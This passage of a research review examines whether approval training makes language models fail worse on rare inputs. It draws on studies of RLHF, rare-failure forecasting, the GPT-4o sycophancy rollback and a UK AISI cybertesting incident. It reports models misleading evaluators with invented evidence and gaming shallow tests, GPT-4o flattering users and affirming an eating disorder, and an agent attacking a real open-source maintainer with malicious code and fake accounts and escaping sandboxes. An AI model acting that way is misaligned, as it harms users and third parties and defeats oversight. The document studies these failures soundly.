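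The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built for the task and one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually tried only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
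|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models were hardly more accurate. After RLHF, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed all the evaluators' tests.

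In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. The models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. In programming, though, a program supplied the imperfect reward, so an automatic check can cause the same problem if it is as shallow as a hurried evaluator's.

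These failures extended beyond rare inputs and a minority of evaluators. They are relevant to the hypothesis mainly because convincing mistakes are harder to catch than obvious ones, and so potentially more harmful.

The result is also in dispute. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code for the experiments. (Carroll also co-led the work on exploitable users.) It reports that training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models weren't given the passages, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it.

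Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using complete passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains much of the original model's failure to improve, but other changes may have mattered too.

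Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, arguing that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real evaluators often lack the time to check an answer against a long source. Both points are plausible, but a model that can't see the relevant passage can learn little except how to sound right. The original study is good evidence about training under those conditions but much weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

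This criticism applies less to the programming result. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The critics didn't repeat the human study for either task, so it is unknown whether evaluators would still find a properly trained model's mistakes more convincing.

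## Estimating rare failures and training against them

A model that fails on one prompt in a million will probably pass a test of 100,000 prompts without a single failure. The tester can still estimate an upper bound on its failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n prompts with no failures is about 3/n. After a million prompts with no failures, the rate could still be three in a million, which would mean about 30,000 failures in ten billion uses.

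The bound is much weaker for any one kind of rare input. If one kind makes up one prompt in 100,000, a million random tests contain about ten examples of it. If the model passes all ten, a tester can conclude only that its failure rate on such prompts is probably below 26%. Comparing a model before and after approval training takes even more data. A tester would need about 24 million prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from one to two in a million.

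Commercial aviation faces the same problem. It aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and confirming that by counting alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the aviation target only as an analogy, because AI safety lacks the long failure records and stable conditions that make such a target meaningful. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate of failures too rare to expect in a test.

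### Sampling from a less safe copy

Importance sampling makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. They first make an unsafe version of the model by steering its internal activity. They then sample replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model, π, relative to its probability under the unsafe version, π_unsafe:

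P(harm) = average of harm(y) · π(y|x) / π_unsafe(y|x)

The average is over replies y from the unsafe version, and harm(y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in a million draws and the unsafe version gives one once in ten. Suppose also that every harmful reply is 100,000 times as probable under the unsafe version. A thousand draws from the unsafe version yield about 100 harmful replies, each with a weight of 1/100,000. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 draws gives the original model's rate of one in a million. Collecting 100 harmful replies from the original model would take about 100 million draws.

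The method works only if the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful reply as the original, because it will miss any reply that the unsafe version practically never gives. A few replies with very large weights can also make the estimate unstable. The method measures rare outputs on a prompt that the tester already has, so it doesn't find the rare inputs on which a model fails.

Testers can apply the same idea to inputs by oversampling prompts that are likely to cause failures and weighting each by how common it really is. Researchers have tried this on artificial prompts, whose frequencies they knew, to estimate how often a model's most probable next token would be one particular rare token. They compared it with extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's token scores on ordinary prompts. Suppose the rare token scores on average 10 below the highest-scoring other token,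 and this gap has a standard deviation of 2. If the gap follows a bell curve, the rare token scores highest on about three prompts in ten million. This estimate assumes the bell curve holds five standard deviations from its centre, where the researcher has no data.

The correction is harder for real users' prompts because nobody knows their exact frequencies. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) also object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

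### Extending the line through the highest risks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare failures from tests that may contain none. They rely on the fact that a prompt can be close to causing a failure even if the model happens to reply safely. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour in a single reply its elicitation probability. The forecast takes four steps:

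1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and keeps very small probabilities apart.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the rarity of interest, such as one prompt in 100,000.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Going ten times further into the tail divides the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. If the trend continues, one prompt in 10,000 has a probability of at least 10^−2.7 (0.2%), and one in 100,000 has at least 10^−1.8 (1.7%). A developer who expects 100,000 such prompts can then decide whether it is acceptable for the worst one to elicit the behavior about once in 60 tries.

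The straight line has some basis in extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share above a given score becomes nearly linear in the tail. The theory also allows two other shapes, so the assumption of a straight line may not hold for a given model.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases,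 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that weren't within a factor of ten must have been far off.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

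Another experiment comes closer to rare inputs that arise by accident. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, which are a developer's instructions to an assistant, for ordinary uses such as sales or medical advice. With these prompts in place, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in forecasting the worst system prompt's effect was only 0.06 orders of magnitude. It rose to 0.19 in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad answer. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it would do in a real task.

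The same measurements can distinguish rare inputs that routinely cause a failure from ordinary inputs that occasionally do. Jones and colleagues forecast the share of prompts that produce the failure with a probability above some threshold, such as 50%. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one reply. That chance can be high even if no prompt is especially risky, so only the first forecast is relevant to the hypothesis.

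The tests on dangerous substances covered two assistants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and their base models. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing the assistants with their base models, but the main results pool all four because the tests were meant to check the forecasts. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in use. If users start asking for something new, the line no longer describes the prompts they send.

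### Where the forecasts go wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out why the line can miss even when both sets of prompts come from the same source. They call the test prompts the fit set and compare the forecast with the highest score in a larger deployment set. Apart from a remainder that is small for many tails, the difference between forecast and actual score is

error = T + C − G

The first term, T, is noise from the random draw of prompts. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor. It usually pushes the forecast up, because the method makes the fitted line too steep. For example, the method treats the highest of 44 scores as a one-in-45 event, although that score is on average further into the tail.

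The curvature term, C, depends on the shape of the tail. The straight line overshoots if the rise in scores slows towards the rarest prompts, and undershoots if it speeds up.

The last term, G, appears when the deployment set contains a dangerous kind of prompt that the fit set lacks. If that kind makes up 0.32% of prompts, a fit set of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 will almost always contain at least one. The line then describes only the common prompts, so the forecast can be far too low. No method that uses only common prompts can correct this if those prompts' scores carry little information about the rare ones.

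Lowering every score by the same factor makes the model safer but doesn't change the shape of the tail, so the forecast still underestimates the worst score by the same factor. Suppose the scores of common prompts reach 1, 2 and 3 at rarities of one in 10, 100 and 1,000. The line through these points predicts 4 for one prompt in 10,000, but a rare kind of prompt scores 10. If safety training halves every score, the line predicts 2 and the rare prompt scores 5, which is still two and a half times the forecast.

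Training that didn't neglect rare prompts relative to common ones would also produce an equal proportional improvement. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that safety training can instead lower the scores of common prompts more than those of a rare kind, which makes the forecast worse even as average risk falls. To detect this neglect, a researcher would compare both the height and the shape of the tail before and after training.

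Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 prompts in the fit set, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the highest actual probability was typically several times the forecast or more, ranging from 5 times for Gemma 3 1B to 246 times for Gemma 3 27B. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

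Rare prompts were therefore riskier than forecast from common ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But the result depends on how many prompts the forecast is based on. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the same kind of score for Qwen3-0.6B on a wider set of flagged prompts, the forecast was too low on average when fitted to 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. They suspect that scores level off near an upper limit.

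We also can't tell from the eleven models whether approval training caused the pattern, because the researchers tested only one version of each. They use "pretrained" to mean before their own fine-tuning, and the Qwen3-0.6B model, for instance, had already gone through post-training. Its base model might have the same tail or a worse one.

### Making the worst failures predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small fit set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the forecast's squared error.

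A model could reduce this error by becoming more dangerous, for example if its common prompts became as risky as its rare ones. In a trial that did not guard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only the parts of each update that would lower a score.

The researchers tested it in two artificial settings. In the password game, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a search algorithm had tailored to the model. In the gridworld, an agent had to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. For comparison, they trained models to minimize risk directly, which in the gridworld meant maximizing the ordinary return.

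| Setting and training | Squared forecast error divided by | Worst case | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password game, forecast training | about 60 | Leak probability down about 40 orders of magnitude | Normal replies to 14–16 of 16 prompts |
| Password game, direct | less than 6 | Leak probability down about 40 orders of magnitude | Normal replies to 0–9 of 16 prompts |
| Gridworld, forecast training | 14 | Regret down to 1/3.5 | Average return up 27% |
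| Gridworld, direct | 15 | Regret down to 1/2.6 | Average return up 18% |

Regret is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible. In the gridworld, forecast training was clearly more accurate than direct training only after the researchers also applied a simple correction to the forecasts. The errors then fell by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for direct training.

The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so it would miss a model that had learned to leak the password later instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with a 4-billion-parameter model. It leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies before training, and in none after either kind of training.

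The direct method is more relevant to the hypothesis because it minimized average risk over prompts or layouts where dangerous ones were as rare as in the final test, and it still greatly improved the worst case. So optimizing an average doesn't have to sacrifice rare inputs, at least when the training data include them and the score is accurate. Approval training often meets neither condition. In the password game, the direct method did damage ordinary replies, but the harm was to common inputs rather than rare ones.

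In the first attempts with real toxic prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models stopped giving usable replies, and many replies were mostly asterisks. The KL penalty had covered only the first generated token, which opens a private reasoning block, and not the first token of the reply. A gentler version with the penalty in the right place reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

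Even this version made some prompts riskier in absolute terms, though not the most dangerous ones. Across 40 sets of unfamiliar prompts, the highest probability of an offensive reply fell about fiftyfold on average, but every set contained at least one prompt for which the probability rose, by about tenfold at most. A developer who looked only at the average or the highest probability would have missed these increases.

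### Giving more weight to bad cases

If optimizing average performance causes fragility, giving bad cases more weight in the objective should reduce the worst failures but lower the average somewhat, as it did for Newman and colleagues' cautious forest planter. Researchers can test this by changing the objective while keeping the data and the model the same.

Distributionally robust training minimizes the loss under the worst mix of prompts within some distance ρ of the training mix. Risk-averse training can minimize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Group-robust training minimizes the loss on whichever group of prompts has the highest loss.

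The earlier model with one parameter θ shows the tradeoff to expect between common and rare prompts. Its loss is θ² on common prompts and (θ − 1)² on rare ones, which make up 1% of all prompts.

| Objective | Best θ | Loss, common | Loss, rare | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 |
| Worst mix, ρ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.79 | 0.020 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.046 |
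| Worst group | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The more an objective protects rare prompts, the higher the average loss. A second parameter would remove both this increase and the conflict between common and rare prompts, so the size of the increase indicates how strong the conflict is.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) tests the first of these methods on preference data. At each training step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples and shifts weight from the easiest to the hardest. The parameter ρ limits how much of the total weight it can move. At ρ = 0.1 the limit is a tenth, and at ρ = 1 the hardest example in the batch can get all the weight.

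They trained reward models and DPO models from a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma using 400,000 comparisons. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the DPO models' accuracy on familiar data and two unfamiliar datasets, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench.

| ρ | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, familiar data | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 72.3% | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
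| 0.1 | 72.7% | 61.3% | 68.9% | 61.9% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 0.8 | 54.1% | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Mild robustness made little difference to the reward models' overall accuracy, which rose from 72.3% to 72.9%, within the variation between runs. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on difficult chat fell from 45.0% to 42.5%, and the fall is more certain than the rise. The predicted trade-off was that unusual cases would improve as common ones got worse, but stronger settings ruined the reward models in every category, including ordinary chat. One possible reason is that the hardest comparisons in a batch include many where the label is wrong or people disagree, so the training concentrates on noise.

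With robust DPO, accuracy on familiar data rose by 3.6 points as ρ increased, and at ρ = 0.8 it was higher than with standard training on all three datasets. If standard DPO had been gaining accuracy on common cases by losing it on rare ones, moving weight away from easy comparisons should have lowered accuracy on familiar data. More likely, standard DPO had not learned all it could from its data, and giving hard comparisons more weight helped on familiar and unfamiliar data. Mandal and colleagues also tested a robust version of reinforcement learning, using 5,000 prompts. Most settings changed accuracy by about a point or less on both kinds of data.

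These results count against a strong conflict between common and rare inputs, but only for small models and modest shifts. They also test only half of the prediction, because Mandal and colleagues report average accuracy on other datasets, not how often or how badly the models fail on their worst prompts. A robust objective might have reduced those failures without the reported averages showing it. The evidence is also mixed on whether training for robustness lowers accuracy on common inputs, since the reward model trained on paraphrases lost some accuracy on unaltered items.

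Group-robust and CVaR training would test the idea more directly because they target the prompts where the model does worst. Mandal and colleagues note that Ramesh and colleagues have already applied group robustness to RLHF. Group-robust training, like multicalibration, requires someone to define the groups first. CVaR doesn't need groups, and Schwarzer and Niekum cite its use elsewhere in reinforcement learning. But it treats rare and mislabelled prompts alike if both have a high loss, which may be the same problem that ruined the reward models at large ρ.

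### Power laws in the severity of failures

HOT predicts a power law in the size of losses, but the power law that Jones and colleagues report describes how the elicitation probability of the worst prompt grows with the number of prompts. Elicitation probability can't exceed 1, and it doesn't measure harm. A prompt that always produces a rude word has a higher elicitation probability than one that sometimes makes the model recommend a fatal dose. A model could therefore fit their power law perfectly even if all its failures were equally harmful.

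Other writers assume from the start that harm is heavy-tailed. Navaie, for instance, argues from this premise that average performance is a poor guide to safety. The argument is sound if the premise holds, but it isn't evidence that approval training makes the harm from language models heavy-tailed.

Measuring severity would require a scale with real units, such as money lost or people injured. A five-point harm rating can rank failures, but it can't show whether one is a thousand times worse than another. Measuring severity would also require many failures. In the PLR model with b = 1, only about ten in 1,000 failures would be at least 100 times as harmful as the smallest, which is too few to tell a power law from a log-normal distribution. If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, collecting even 10,000 failures means checking about 100 million conversations.

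## What deployed systems show

By April 2025, about 500 million people were using OpenAI's ChatGPT every week. Some bring it problems that no tester would think of, so its failures in use could be the best evidence of how it handles rare inputs. Outsiders see only a small part of that evidence, mostly through company summaries, legal complaints and a few government tests.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that it flattered them. OpenAI withdrew the update within a week and published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), details what changed in training.

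OpenAI scores its models' replies on several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had seemed beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

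Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and two changes each shift the difference by 0.6 points in favor of flattery. The honest reply still leads by 0.4 points after either change alone, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 after both. If λ is 0.05 and the reference model is equally likely to give either reply, the chance of flattery rises from 0.03% with one change to 98% with both.

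OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the trial users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

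The user trial was a poor check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal also used. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will probably get them in a trial too, whether or not its replies are good for people. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their assistant with a second reward model that was not used to train it.

The update probably did most people little harm. It changed ChatGPT's default personality, so it reached users of all kinds, and many may have received nothing worse than undeserved praise. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. The same reply could have seriously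 harmed a real patient. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a count of such conversations.

The episode doesn't fit the hypothesis very well, because flattery became more common on ordinary prompts as well as unusual ones. It looks more like the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues analyzed, in which raters prefer the bad reply. It also partly resembles what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users, since OpenAI saw ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

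Both the updated model and the one that replaced it had gone through reinforcement learning with signals that included users' ratings, so comparing them can help show the effects of choosing and weighting rewards differently, but not whether approval training does worse than imitation. Even the role of the thumbs-up data is uncertain, because several things changed at once. OpenAI could test it by repeating the training with all the other changes but without that data, but neither account reports such a test.

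### Users in crisis

Six months later, OpenAI estimated how many of its users were in situations where a bad reply could be dangerous. The percentages in the table below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder converted them into numbers of people by assuming roughly 800 million weekly users, a figure Raicu attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

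| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so the numbers of people can't be added together. For suicide, the share of messages also covers a wider range of signs than the share of users does.

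These figures count people who showed signs of trouble and don't measure whether ChatGPT harmed them. Any group of 800 million people would include many with these problems, and the model may have helped some of them. The estimates are also rough. Suppose that 700 users in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,630 people, only 630 of them correctly. An uncorrected count would put the share at 0.16% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI likewise compares the problem to screening for a rare disease.

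Even so, the shares help explain why a small user trial can miss a serious fault. Among 10,000 users in a given week, about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania and about 15 signs of suicidal planning. If the model failed all of them, the average rating over all 10,000 users would hardly change.

OpenAI then retrained GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies, analyzed the model's replies and rated their safety. In the next table, the first two columns of figures show how often the August 2025 version and the retrained version complied with OpenAI's guidelines on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations of each kind. The third column is calculated from the first two. The fourth is OpenAI's estimate for real conversations, and the last shows how clinicians judged the retrained model against GPT-4o.

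| Kind of conversation | Compliant before | Compliant after | Fall in failures, tests | Fall in failures, real use | Fall in bad replies since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the 27% doesn't mean that the August model failed most people with psychosis. If OpenAI chose the conversations partly because earlier models had failed on them, almost any different model would have scored somewhat better. The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on this. They also show an improvement, but a smaller one from a different starting point, and the clinicians agreed with one another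 only 71–77% of the time.

This is fairly good evidence that post-training can greatly improve behaviour on rare inputs when a developer targets them. It counts against the idea that improving behaviour on common inputs must make it worse on rare ones, although OpenAI's figures don't show whether the gains on rare inputs made anything else worse. The low starting scores are consistent with relative neglect of rare inputs, since the August model had already been post-trained when it failed on these conversations. But OpenAI gives no scores for the base model or the SFT model on the same conversations, and those models might have done better or much worse.

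OpenAI also published the percentage reduction in bad replies in real use but not the rate it started from, so the number of bad replies is unknown. If 10% of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania got a bad reply in a given week before retraining, a 65% reduction would leave about 19,600. If 1% did, it would leave about 1,960. Some of the improvement in real use may also have come from changes outside the model, such as easier access to crisis hotlines and sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

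Harm can also be concentrated in a small group even if a model treats everyone the same. Suppose an assistant gives every user the same share of flattering replies, and each flattering reply does 1,000 times as much harm to a person planning suicide as to anyone else. The 0.15% of users planning suicide would then suffer 60% of the total harm. This concentration comes entirely from users' circumstances, so finding a similar pattern among ChatGPT's users wouldn't prove that training had made the model treat the most harmed users worse.

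### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about its products' safety, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. Florida brought a similar suit in June, and private plaintiffs have brought many more.

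The states cite sycophancy, along with the models' imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win people's trust. Even if true, this allegation about motives would leave open whether the agreeableness came from approval training, the model's standing instructions or imitation of example answers.

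OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for younger users, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. Both figures could be right and all of the states' examples true, because the average can be that low even if a few teenagers spend many hours a day on ChatGPT.

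No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Even if the states prove all of them, the examples can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT fails, because lawyers choose examples that clearly show harm. The states are also suing under consumer protection laws, where much depends on what OpenAI told the public, so a court could rule for either side without settling what caused the model's replies.

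### Severe conduct by an agent under test

In the most serious recent case, a model was working alone over many steps instead of talking to a user. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5.

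In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe it couldn't solve the task legitimately, but it misbehaved in some runs without that mistake too.

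Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how repeatable the conduct was by replaying the worst run from just before the model submitted the code, with simulated websites in place of real ones. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack or its preparations for it in every run. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three runs out of 25, so the instruction had far more effect than all the evidence that someone would get hurt.

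When the researchers stopped and asked the model directly, it usually said the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, as long as the summary contained enough of the added information. The researchers suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This would be an example of relative neglect if direct questions were much more common in training, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether they were.

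Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 new simulated hacking scenarios and ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI several times on each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
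| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Difficult hacking tasks with open internet access are rare, but severe misconduct was common when Mythos 5 was given one. This fits the pattern of a model that fails consistently on one kind of rare input. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had rated its overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's scenarios, however, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Two models can therefore look alike in a broad assessment but behave very differently in one unusual setting. The real difference in rates may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for more text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further if it had more room.

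The rates depend heavily on the scenario. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in the 100 new scenarios, but both often continued the attack in the replays. When Anthropic tested the same two models in a replay of a separate incident involving Mythos 5, they took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company called concerning. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, but estimating the rate of harm in ordinary use from AISI's 60% would require knowing how often real tasks resemble the scenarios.

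After the incidents, Anthropic became less confident about its models overall. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". The next version seems to behave better. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found in controlled tests that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Only a few organisations approved by Anthropic can use Mythos, but the tests are also relevant to the public version, Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

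None of these assessments isolates the effect of approval training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let it continue. They call their evidence indirect because they don't have details of the training. If they are right, rewards from a program that checks whether a task is complete could have caused the problem without any human approval. Testing a version of Mythos 5 trained only with supervised fine-tuning on the same 100 scenarios would show whether reinforcement learning made the problem worse, though that version might be too weak to attempt an attack.

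### Why incident records look severe

People are more likely to report failures that shock them. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 mild failures and 10 severe ones, and users report one in 1,000 of the mild failures and half of the severe ones. The record would then contain 10 mild failures and 5 severe ones, so a third of the reported failures would be severe, compared with about a thousandth of all failures. Such records would seem to support the hypothesis even if training had affected rare and common inputs equally.

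Some failures also please the user, and these may hardly appear in the record. Someone ChatGPT has talked into a bad decision may give the reply a thumbs up. Relatives, doctors or journalists are more likely to notice once the consequences become serious, so sycophancy tends to enter the record late and in its worst forms.

Incident counts over time are also hard to interpret because use has grown. ChatGPT went from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to about 800 million in October. Even if each user's risk had stayed the same, incidents would have risen by about 60%.

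An advantage of tests by governments and companies is that the testers know how many runs there were. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, an entry in a public collection of AI failures, groups all 19 of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test as a single incident. AISI also published the number of runs for the two models involved, so readers can calculate a rate. They can rarely do this for complaints about chatbots, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar conversations went well. Even AISI might have missed the behaviour if the agent had been less conspicuous. The first sign was data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI has since begun checking its older tests for similar conduct.

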